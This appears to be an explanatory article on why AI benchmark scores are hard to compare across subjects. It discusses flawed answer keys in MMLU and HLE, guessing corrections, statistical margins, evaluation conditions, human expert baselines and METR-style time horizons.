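| MMLU subject | Flawed questions out of 100 | Of these, wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 |
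| Professional law | 18 | 2 |
| Abstract algebra | 9 | 6 |
| College biology | 2 | 1 |
| College mathematics | 1 | 0 |
| High school chemistry | 1 | 0 |
| College physics | 0 | 0 |

The other flaws include unclear wording and questions with several correct options. These flaws have little to do with the subjects themselves. High school chemistry has almost no errors, but in college chemistry some questions ran over several lines in the original source, and whoever converted them entered part of the question as option A and lost option D.

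These differences alone can create a gap between two subjects' scores. GPT-4o scored 61% on all 100 college chemistry questions and 71% on the 75 sound ones, so it must have matched the key on about eight of the 25 flawed ones. A model that can answer 90% of sound questions in both physics and chemistry would score 90% in college physics. In college chemistry, it would score about 76% if it matched the key on as many flawed questions as GPT-4o did, and about 68% if it matched none. The gap would be 14 to 22 points with no difference in ability. A formula that adjusts for the score ceiling can remove some of this gap.

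HLE's error rate is more disputed. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, audited the exam's text-only biology and chemistry questions using AI and human experts. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, a likely cause is that HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

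Phan and colleagues replied with their own audits of 200 questions, in which experts disputed 15.4% of the answers across the exam and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They argued that questions this specialised need several reviewers, since one may know of an old paper that the others have missed. If they had counted every question that a single reviewer disputed, the 18% would have risen to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. This difference in counting explains much of the gap between the two audits, but the number of wrong answers is still uncertain because a panel of experts can also be mistaken.

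Neither audit shows that HLE's answer keys are much worse in one subject than in another. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the exam, so the organisers' two figures imply a rate of about 15% in the other subjects. With samples of a few hundred questions, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. FutureHouse's higher figure can't be compared with one for mathematics or physics, because FutureHouse didn't audit those subjects.

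### Do cleaned versions make subjects easier to compare?

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models tried the question eight times as a cross-check, and the researchers' own experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs for the others, which produced 1,143 corrected questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

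The seven models in the results table scored between 8 and 12 points higher on the revised text-only part of the exam. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33% to 43%. On questions whose wording or answer key had changed, the gains were 30 to 40 points, which implies that these questions make up roughly a quarter of the text-only part. The gains were largest in physics and in biology and medicine, and smaller in chemistry and computer science. The original scores therefore understated the models' ability by different amounts in different subjects.

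The type of flaw also differed by subject. Among the questions that failed the initial check, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of those in biology and medicine to be wrong. In physics and engineering, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers and could not decide whether most of the others were correct. These percentages cover only questions that had failed the check, so they are much higher than the rates for the whole exam.

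The cleaned scores may overstate the gains, because models helped to find the suspect questions and suggested some of the repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but some new answer keys could still have shifted towards the answers that models tend to give. The repairs also covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers most reliably. Flawed humanities questions mostly went into the uncertain set, so the confirmed part of HLE-Verified covers a narrower range of subjects than HLE.

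FutureHouse has released its own vetted subset of biology and chemistry questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. A model's score on it would probably look too high next to a mathematics score from the original HLE, because only the Gold subset has had questions with doubtful answer keys removed. Scores on HLE-Diamond are also not interchangeable with scores on the full exam, because going from 2,500 questions to 1,000 can change both the difficulty mix and the balance of subjects.

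### What the questions in each subject ask for

Even if the answer keys were perfect and every subject were screened identically, an exam's "chemistry" and "mathematics" scores would still depend on which questions someone collected under those names. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE and chemistry 7%, so the total score largely reflects mathematics. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 976 mathematics questions among the 2,158 text-only ones, or 45%. The chemistry score depends on only about 175 questions, so at a score of 50% its standard error is 3.8 points, against 1.6 for mathematics. The uncertainty is greater if a few writers supplied many of the questions, because a model that knows one writer's speciality will tend to get all of that writer's questions right.

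MMLU-Pro has a comparable problem with its sources. One website supplied 93% of the engineering questions and 65% of the chemistry questions, but none in law, health or history. The subjects also require different kinds of work. Wang and colleagues describe mathematics and physics as heavy on calculation and reasoning, and history and psychology as heavy on knowledge. Their scores from 2024 show how much this matters:

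| MMLU-Pro subject | Rejected by the screen | Final questions that faced the screen | GPT-4o | InternMath-20B-Plus | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16% | 63% | 76% | 56% | 26% |
| Physics | 27% | 32% | 75% | 24% | 28% |
| Engineering | 38% | 7% | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| History | 57% | 100% | 70% | 21% | 48% |
| Law | 35% | 100% | 51% | 15% | 34% |
| Psychology | 54% | 62% | 79% | 42% | 59% |

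InternMath, a model specialised in mathematics, and Command R, a general model, score 37% and 38% overall. But InternMath scores 36 points higher in mathematics than in history, while Command R scores 21 points lower. Which subject is harder therefore depends on the model, even on the same exam with the same rules. These models are old, and today's best models score much higher, which leaves less room for such wide gaps.

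GPT-4o scored 20 points lower in engineering than in physics, and there are several possible explanations. Wang and colleagues attribute the low engineering scores to the website's questions, which require complex derivations and multi-step calculations. But their reviewers also found 483 wrong answers and 862 unusable questions in the material from that site. Any errors they missed would lower the engineering score most, since nearly all the engineering questions came from that site.

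Flawed questions could explain at most about 20 of the 28 points by which GPT-4o scored lower in law than in psychology. Professional law supplied 87% of the law questions in the original pool, and Gema and colleagues found 18% of its questions flawed, most often because more than one option was correct. If every flawed question had survived both the screen and the expert review, about a quarter of MMLU-Pro's law questions would be flawed. A model able to answer 79% of sound law questions could then score as low as 59%, 20 points lower. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the reviewers were looking for such flaws. The rest of the gap could come from harder questions or from a weaker grasp of law.

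## What can simple rescaling of scores correct?

Reweighting an exam by difficulty requires a difficulty estimate for every question, which leaderboard readers rarely have. Simpler adjustments need only the scores and a few facts about the exam, such as the number of options per question.

### Correcting for guessing

The usual correction for guessing supposes that a model knows the answers to some questions and picks at random on the rest. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected score is

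score = k + (1 − k) × floor

where the floor is the exam's guessing floor. Solving for k gives the corrected score:

k = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

After correcting for guessing, a score of 62.5% on questions with four options becomes (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 50%. A score of 55% on questions with ten options becomes (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90, which is also 50%. The 7.5-point gap between the raw scores came entirely from the number of options.

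Subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer also corrects for guessing. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, awards one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(number of options − 1) for a wrong one. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests models on the audiovisual arts, corrects each item separately because the number of options varies between items.

The correction changes low scores the most. On GPQA Diamond, it lowers the PhD experts' score from 65% to 53% and the skilled non-experts' score from 34% to 12%, but the best model's score only from 96.3% to 95.1%.

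Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adopted this correction in 2024 for the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard (InfoQ, 2024). On raw averages, the hardest of the leaderboard's six benchmarks seemed to be MMLU-Pro and a set of competition mathematics problems. After the correction, they were GPQA and the mathematics problems. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that most models of the time were close to random guessing on GPQA, which the raw scores had not shown. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a corrected score of 4.9%, equivalent to about 29% before correction on a four-option exam. The correction also changed the benchmarks' weights in the overall average, since one raw point on GPQA became 1.33 corrected points and one on MMLU-Pro became 1.11.

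### When models don't guess blindly

A model that can't identify the right answer may still be able to rule out some wrong ones. Suppose it knows 40% of the answers in each of two subjects, and on every other question it eliminates half of the options and guesses among the rest. It scores 70% in the subject with four options per question and 52% in the subject with ten. Correcting for chance changes these scores to 60% and 47%, so a 13-point gap remains even though the model knows the same share of answers in both subjects.

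*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests how much models gain from eliminating wrong options. Questions on the same topic were grouped and their options combined into one list, from which the model had to assign an answer to each question. On MMLU-Pro, each group had three questions and 30 options. Gemma 4 26B scored 72.5% on the ordinary version. Under the guessing formula, this means it knew about 69% of the answers and should have scored about 70% on the combined version, but it scored 51.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest of the 11 models, lost about one point, close to what the formula predicts.

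The combined task is also longer, which might have lowered scores by itself. Eltahir and colleagues tested this on a reading exam by keeping the list the same length but replacing the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions. Every model then scored at least as well as on the ordinary version. So length alone doesn't explain the losses on the reading exam, but the researchers did not report this test for MMLU-Pro.

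Guessing can also earn less than the formula expects. The 24% of HLE's questions that are multiple choice have five or more options, so random answering would earn at most 4.8% on the whole exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7%. If the floor is 4.8%, its corrected score is −2%, but the share of answers a model knows can't be negative. The score is this low because Phan and colleagues used GPT-4o, among other models, to screen the questions.

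### Correcting for wrong answer keys

When wrong answer keys put the score ceiling below 100%, the formula can use that ceiling in place of 1:

corrected score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the MMLU example from the previous section, a model scored 90% in college physics and about 68% in college chemistry, where 25 of the 100 questions were flawed and the model matched the answer key on none of them. Rescaling with a floor of 25% for both subjects and ceilings of 100% for physics and 75% for chemistry gives corrected scores of 87% and 86%, which reduces the gap from 22 points to about one.

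But the model might match some of the flawed keys. If it matches eight of them, its score is about 76%, which the formula turns into an impossible 102%. A ceiling of 83% would lower the result to 88%. The ceiling therefore depends on both the number of flawed keys and how often a capable model's answers match them.

For HLE, uncertainty about the ceiling is larger than many of the score gaps readers want to interpret. Suppose a model scores 60% on the biology and chemistry questions. If 18% of the answer keys are wrong, as the organisers' audit suggests, the corrected score is about 73%, ignoring the small guessing floor. If 29% are wrong, as FutureHouse found, it is about 85%.

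### Measuring a model against other models

Another approach is to compare a model's score with those of a pool of other models. A z-score is how many standard deviations the score lies above or below the pool's average, where the standard deviation measures the spread of the pool's scores. A percentile is the share of the pool that the model beats, and a rank is its place in the order. None of these requires a known floor or ceiling, because all three stay the same if every score on an exam is shifted by a constant or multiplied by the same positive number.

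Rescaled scores can depend on which models are in the pool. The next table uses the ordinary multiple-choice scores that Eltahir and colleagues measured for eleven models, including gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The same six models, gpt-oss-20b among them, score highest on both exams.

| gpt-oss-20b | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 55.7% |
| z-score among all 11 models | +0.36 | +0.29 |
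| z-score among the six strongest | −1.04 | −0.61 |
| Other models beaten, out of 10 | 50% | 70% |
| Other models beaten, out of the five in the top six | 0% | 40% |

Removing the five weakest models moves gpt-oss-20b from above average to below average on both exams. Its z-score is slightly higher on MMLU-Pro in the full pool, but clearly higher on GPQA in the smaller one. Its percentile is higher on GPQA in both pools, so the choice between z-scores and percentiles can also change which exam looks like the model's stronger one.

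However large the pool of models, a z-score of 0 means average for that pool, so treating a 0 in chemistry and a 0 in mathematics as equal ability assumes that the pool is equally able in both. If every model gained ten points in mathematics and none in chemistry, all the z-scores would stay the same.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

Even without any difference in ability, a model would score somewhat differently on two sets of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an exam's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error is

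standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of items)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. At a score of 90%, the margin is about 4 points on 198 items and 13 points on 20. Rescaling stretches this margin along with the score. After the correction for guessing, the 4.2-point margin for 198 four-option items becomes 5.6 points.

A score for a single subject is based on far fewer items than a score for the whole exam. According to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), GPQA Diamond has 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology. The next table gives the number of items and the 95% margin for each subject. The margins are for scores of 90% on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro and 60% on HLE, which is roughly what the best models score. The HLE counts are estimated from each subject's share of the exam, and the count for biology includes medicine.

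| Subject | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | 1,351 items, ±1.6 | about 1,025 items, ±3.0 |
| Physics | 86 items, ±6.3 | 1,299 items, ±1.6 | about 225 items, ±6.4 |
| Chemistry | 93 items, ±6.1 | 1,132 items, ±1.7 | about 175 items, ±7.3 |
| Biology | 19 items, ±13.5 | 717 items, ±2.2 | about 275 items, ±5.8 |

The branches of mathematics in FrontierMath have the same problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that the benchmark has around 300 questions in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three questions.

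The margin of error on the gap between two subjects' scores is larger than on either score alone, because both scores vary by chance. On GPQA Diamond, when both scores are around 90%, the margin is about 9 points between physics and chemistry and about 15 between chemistry and biology, where a single biology question is worth 5.3 points. A gap of a few points between these subjects could therefore easily be due to chance.

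*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology. If the scores were 90% in physics and 65% in chemistry, the margin of error for the gap would be about 12 points, so chance would be a poor explanation. The study suggests that many of the physics problems break down into simpler mathematical steps, while the chemistry and biology problems depend more on knowledge of the field. But the physics questions may also have been easier for these models.

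MMLU-Pro has enough items per subject for much finer comparisons, but its 14 subjects also create more pairs to compare, 91 in all. If a model were equally good at every subject and the questions were equally hard, we would still expect four or five pairs to differ by more than their 95% margin.

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval becomes unreliable with few items. For a model with 18 right answers out of 20, it gives a range of 77% to 103%, and for a model with 20 out of 20 it gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20 and from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

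Running the exam again removes only part of the uncertainty in a score, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers but keeps the same questions. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Averaging four runs then halves the variance (the square of the standard error) compared with one run, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question when both took the same exam, which cancels some of the chance in the choice of questions. That doesn't work for comparing one model's physics and chemistry scores, because the two subjects have no questions in common.

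### Were the models tested in the same way?

Scores also depend on how the evaluator runs the exam. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and finds that they differ in prompt wording and default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with 198 questions those differences were not statistically significant. The company that hosts an open model can matter more, because some hosts cut answers short or return errors, which an evaluator may count as wrong.

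Developers sometimes report scores for their own models under more favourable conditions than for their rivals' models. According to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 88.7% for GPT-4o using step-by-step reasoning, beside rivals' scores obtained without it. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the rivals' conditions.

Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight models, one per developer, with its own results to see whether developers' figures are generally too high. The published score was higher for six of the eight. Published scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's result (Mistral Large) to 2.8 points above it (Llama 4 Maverick), and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is some evidence against large exaggerations, but the standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so the comparison could easily have missed a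 difference of three or four points. It also included only each developer's best model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model outside the comparison, Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch AI measured 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in how the tests were run.

For comparisons between subjects, the main concern is a condition that helps one subject more than another. Extra reasoning is an example, since the reasoning models in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* gained far more from it in physics than in chemistry or biology. A physics score from a high-effort run and a chemistry score from a low-effort run would exaggerate that contrast. (More effort doesn't always help. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond at its second-highest setting and 96.1% at its highest in Artificial Analysis' runs, a difference of less than one question.)

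Access to tools also differs between exams. Artificial Analysis lets models use tools on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, but not on HLE-Diamond. A model might score lower on HLE-Diamond partly because it has no tools there.

Counting the best of several attempts can create a gap between subjects with equal average scores. Some evaluators report a best-of-five score, which counts a question as solved if any of five attempts is right. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each chemistry question, while in mathematics it always solves half of the questions and never solves the others. Its average score is 50% in both subjects, but its best-of-five score is 97% in chemistry and 50% in mathematics. No formula can convert one kind of score into the other without the results for each question, so the evaluator has to use the same rule for both subjects.

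### The gap that remains

Suppose a chemistry exam and a mathematics exam each have thousands of four-option questions and no errors in their answer keys, and an evaluator runs both under identical conditions. A model has an ability of 1 in both subjects on the Rasch scale. The chemistry questions all have a difficulty of 0 and the mathematics questions all have a difficulty of 2, so the model knows 73% of the answers in chemistry and 27% in mathematics, and it guesses blindly on the rest.

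Suppose a model is equally good at mathematics and another subject, but the mathematics questions are harder. All the questions have four options, and the model knows the answers to 73% of the questions in the other subject and 27% in mathematics. It guesses the rest, so its raw scores are about 80% and 45%. Correcting for guessing recovers the 73% and 27%, but leaves a 46-point gap that comes entirely from the difficulty of the questions. A model that was weaker at mathematics could get the same scores on easier mathematics questions, and rescaling can't distinguish the two cases. One way to distinguish them is to use a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models' scores.

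## Can human performance serve as the common measure of difficulty?

People's scores on the same questions are the obvious candidate for a common measure of difficulty. The model above scored about 80% in one subject and 45% in mathematics. If specialists in the first subject also average 80% on their exam and mathematicians average 45% on theirs, the model performs at expert level in both, and the mathematics questions are harder. If both groups average 80%, the model is weaker at mathematics.

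The Rasch formula shows why this works. Call the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones the odds, and write ln for the natural logarithm. When every question on an exam has the same difficulty,

ln(model's odds) − ln(experts' odds) = model's ability − experts' ability

The exam's difficulty lowers both logarithms equally, so it cancels out, leaving only the model's lead over one particular group of experts. To compare its lead in chemistry with its lead in mathematics, we have to assume that the chemists are as good at chemistry as the mathematicians are at mathematics. The experts' scores can't confirm this, since a low score could mean weak experts or hard questions.

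### Who counts as an expert?

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected human scores from published studies to compare them with models' scores. The table uses its figures for three exams, including the best model scores it had by August. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The last column applies the formula above after correcting both scores for guessing, with four options per question.

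| Exam | Experts | Experts' score | Best model | Lead in points | Lead in Rasch units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Chemistry | PhDs in the field | 43.3% | 80.9% | 37.6 | 2.2 |
| WMDP Biology | PhDs in the field | 60.5% | 87.5% | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPQA's own checkers | 81.2% | 94.6% | 13.4 | 1.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% | 94.6% | 24.9 | 2.2 |

On raw scores, the models do worst in WMDP Chemistry. Measured against experts, that is where they have their largest lead.

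The order of the other two exams depends on which experts represent GPQA. The 81.2% comes from the specialists who checked the questions, and Diamond's selection rule inflates their score. The PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited presumably had no part in choosing the questions, and they scored 11.5 points lower. The models' lead is smaller on GPQA Diamond than on WMDP Biology if the specialists are the baseline, but larger in Rasch units if OpenAI's recruits are.

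The selection rule distorts the non-experts' score in the opposite direction. They scored 21.9% on Diamond, below random guessing. Artificial Analysis reports 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, which is closer to the results on GPQA's main set, where experts scored 67% in biology and 72% in chemistry, and non-experts scored 43% and 31%. Artificial Analysis' figures may therefore describe a larger set of questions than Diamond.

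A PhD in a subject doesn't guarantee expertise in what the exam covers. On GPQA's main set, the chemists scored five points higher in chemistry than the biologists did in biology, but on WMDP they scored 17 points lower, probably because WMDP Chemistry covers material that most chemists never study. If so, part of the models' 38-point lead comes from comparing them with chemists whose expertise is in other areas.

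Some of the lab's other baselines come from very few people. One computer science student scored 40% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Even the average of ten experts would have a standard error of nearly five points if their scores typically differed from it by 15 points. MMLU's makers estimated its 89.8% baseline from the results of strong students, without anyone sitting the exam.

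Human baselines also differ in the time and tools allowed. The lab's human score for FrontierMath is 35%, from about 40 mathematics undergraduates and subject experts who worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. A single problem can take a researcher that long, so more time might have raised the score a lot. The 35% also counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, much like a model's best-of-five score. GPQA's non-experts, by contrast, had an incentive to do well, and their score is an average. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab acknowledges these differences and cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, who concluded that existing human baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons with AI.

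### Placing groups of people on the models' scale

The lab also tried to place people and models on one scale. It started from a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together from a table of scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same framework with different units. The lab added groups of people to the table as if each group were another model.

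| Group | Capability | Human scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU, ScienceQA, TriviaQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond, school and competition mathematics, computer use |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond (both groups), MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath, a finance benchmark |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Competition mathematics, a geography benchmark |

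On this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro is as capable as a domain expert, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data at the time, scores 2.81. Little evidence supports the upper tiers. The committee's score on the finance benchmark is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not a test result. The top-performer tier combines the medallist with the best player on the geography benchmark, who are very unlikely to be the same person. The lab forecast that models would reach this tier by October 2027, but choosing another two exceptional people could move that date considerably.

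The domain-expert tier treats specialists in several subjects as a single test-taker. This assumes that the specialists are equally able in their own fields, which a comparison between subjects needs to establish.

The lab had to leave out 8 of its 38 benchmarks to rank the groups of people sensibly. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above skilled generalists and domain experts. The scale bases difficulty mostly on models' results, so common-sense puzzles that models failed count as very hard. Average people had taken those puzzles and done well, while the experts had mostly taken hard science exams. When the lab filled some of the gaps in the data with guessed scores, most expert groups moved back above average humans, but the estimate for average humans was still too high. Missing data therefore explains part of the problem. The rest may come from using one order of difficulty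 for both people and models, and the lab has since built a version with four separate skills.

### The whole world as the reference group

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose replacing experts with a reference group that is the same for every subject, the population of the world. If a share p of all people would answer a question correctly, its level of difficulty is

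level = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a question that 1% of people would get right is at level 2, and one that 0.1% would get right is at level 3.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimated p. They collected text-only questions with known human success rates from school assessments, reasoning tests and a large British health study. They then gave a language model each question, a description of the people who had attempted it and their success rate, and asked what share of the world's population would succeed. They told the model to consider factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and language.

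In a test of the method, language models predicted a whole sample's success rate from that of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by three or four percentage points on average, compared with about seven for the subgroup's unadjusted rate. On TIMSS, an international school assessment in mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlations with the true rates were about 0.5 to 0.7. The unadjusted rates correlated better, at about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the ranking of difficulty less accurate on the test that most resembles a science exam. Extrapolating to all of humanity is also a much larger step than extrapolating from a subgroup to a sample that includes it.

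The same level on two scales can represent very different difficulty for people. Romero and colleagues took questions that a language model had rated from 0 upwards on separate scales for knowledge, attention and other demands, and estimated how the share of people who would succeed changes with the rating. Each one-level increase divided that share by about 5 for knowledge and about 17 for attention, but hardly changed it for comprehension. Over three levels, the share falls by a factor of about 130 for knowledge and about 4,900 for attention. By human standards, a model that reaches level 4 in both knowledge and attention is therefore much more unusual in attention.

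For expert-level exams, even perfect estimates of p would mix difficulty with how many people study a subject. Suppose one person in 100 has studied university chemistry and one in 1,000 has studied topology. Half of each group can answer a typical question in their field, and nobody else can. The topology question would be rated one level harder on a base-10 scale, although the two questions are equally hard for people who have studied the relevant subject.

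### Human time as a yardstick

An evaluator can also measure difficulty by how long people take, rather than by how many succeed. The best-known measure of this kind is the 50% time horizon, presented in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs, not how long the model runs. For most tasks, METR hires people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average but little prior knowledge of the particular project.

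In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the same idea is applied to nine existing benchmarks with a formula of this form:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, c is the guessing floor and β is the slope. The logarithm of human time replaces difficulty in the Rasch formula. With no guessing floor, a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, the model's chance of success is 65% on a 30-minute task, 50% on a 60-minute task and 35% on a 120-minute task.

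METR estimated both the horizon and the slope where results existed for single tasks or for easy and hard groups of tasks. Where only an overall score existed, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on GPQA's science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's own tasks, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled more slowly, about every 20 months.

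The models of 2025 had similar horizons in science and mathematics, but this doesn't show that they were about equally good at both, because the human times came from different people and methods. For the mathematics contest, the researcher divided the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest, and then adjusted for the success rate of a contestant good enough to rank among the top 250 or so in the United States. Using even stronger contestants would have shortened both the human times and the models' horizons, so the choice of reference group matters as much here as it does for percentage scores. For another set of mathematics problems, the researcher timed their own attempts.

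The slope matters too. Suppose a model scores 90% on questions that all take people 30 minutes, with no guessing. This table shows how its estimated horizon depends on the slope:

| Slope | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.3 hours |
| 0.6 | 6.3 hours |
| 0.25 | 221 hours |

When the slope is low, longer questions are barely harder for the model, and a small change in its score can move the horizon by days. METR found this on GPQA Diamond, where human time seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo, one of the weaker models, but only weakly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well on the long questions as on the short ones. METR left such results out of its main trend.

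Knowledge questions fit the measure badly because a person may need half an hour to look up or work out something that the model has memorised. Multi-step tasks fit it better because longer ones usually contain more steps at which both people and models can fail. Wrong answer keys could also flatten the slope. If most of a strong model's remaining "errors" on GPQA come from bad keys, they will have little to do with how long the questions take people. METR suggested an IRT analysis to check whether this was the reason.

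METR's newest horizons don't help to compare academic subjects, because its tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, but they show that a time-based measure can run out of range. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, but the latest models could already do most of them. METR's page was last updated in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives this model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As models approach this limit, the choice of statistical method affects the result more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the analysis lowered recent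 models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

### Are questions that are hard for people also hard for models?

All of these methods work only if human difficulty predicts model difficulty. Within a single kind of task, it often does. Romero and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which models' success on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams fell smoothly as measures of human difficulty rose. In METR's data, the time people took on competitive programming tasks predicted models' success well.

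Even on METR's tasks, human completion time leaves much of the variation in difficulty unexplained. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and gets mixed results on the rest. If human time captured everything that makes a task hard for GPT-5, its chance of success would be close to 50% on all of them.

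Across different kinds of task, difficulty for people can be no guide at all to difficulty for AI. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* compares simple computer tasks, which people completed about 73% of the time and typically in under two minutes, with finding information in very long texts, which would take most people days of reading. The best AI systems at the time completed just over 40% of the computer tasks but could search the long texts quickly.

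A model may also have seen the questions before, which makes them easier for it without changing how hard people find them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classified 13.8% of MMLU's questions as contaminated, meaning they had probably leaked into training data. The share was 18.1% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and 66.7% in the worst-affected subject. Changing the questions' surface form lowered six models' accuracy by 7 points on average, and by about 20 points in law and ethics. Contamination can't fully explain these drops, since it was most common in the sciences and the largest drops were elsewhere. Rewording a legal question may also make it harder to understand. But comparing models with people who have never seen the questions will exaggerate the models' ability more in subjects where more questions have leaked.

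*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026 to test the easy end of the human scale. It has 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers tested 18 models repeatedly and measured how often a single answer was right and how consistently a model succeeded.

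The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, so nearly everything on the exam that is easy for people is also easy for these models. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on all four attempts. The five models passed an average of 85.8% of families on this measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

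These two results are closer than they look. If a model had an independent 97% chance on each of the 16 answers, it would pass only 61% of families. The actual pass rate is much higher, so the failures must be concentrated in a minority of families. But models can sometimes succeed on those tasks too. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for one success within four attempts, instead of requiring success every time, the top five models passed every family. The same task can therefore count as easy or hard for the same model, depending on which standard the evaluator uses. Human baselines rarely include the repeated attempts needed to make this distinction for people.

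The exam can't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks in general, because each original question was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The reviewers also looked for failures that would seem absurd. One of the five models was small and fast, so the strongest models may never have got some of the questions wrong.

The single-attempt scores are still hard to reconcile with one human scale of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra answers about 96% of GPQA Diamond's questions correctly, roughly the same share as the top five models on the First Exam. Suppose the First Exam's elementary questions were four Rasch units easier for models than GPQA Diamond's, a cautious guess at the gap between a task for most adults and a question for PhDs. A model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond should then miss fewer than one elementary question in a thousand,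 but the top models miss 20 to 40. The elementary questions were selected because a model had got them wrong, which explains some of this excess but probably not all of it.

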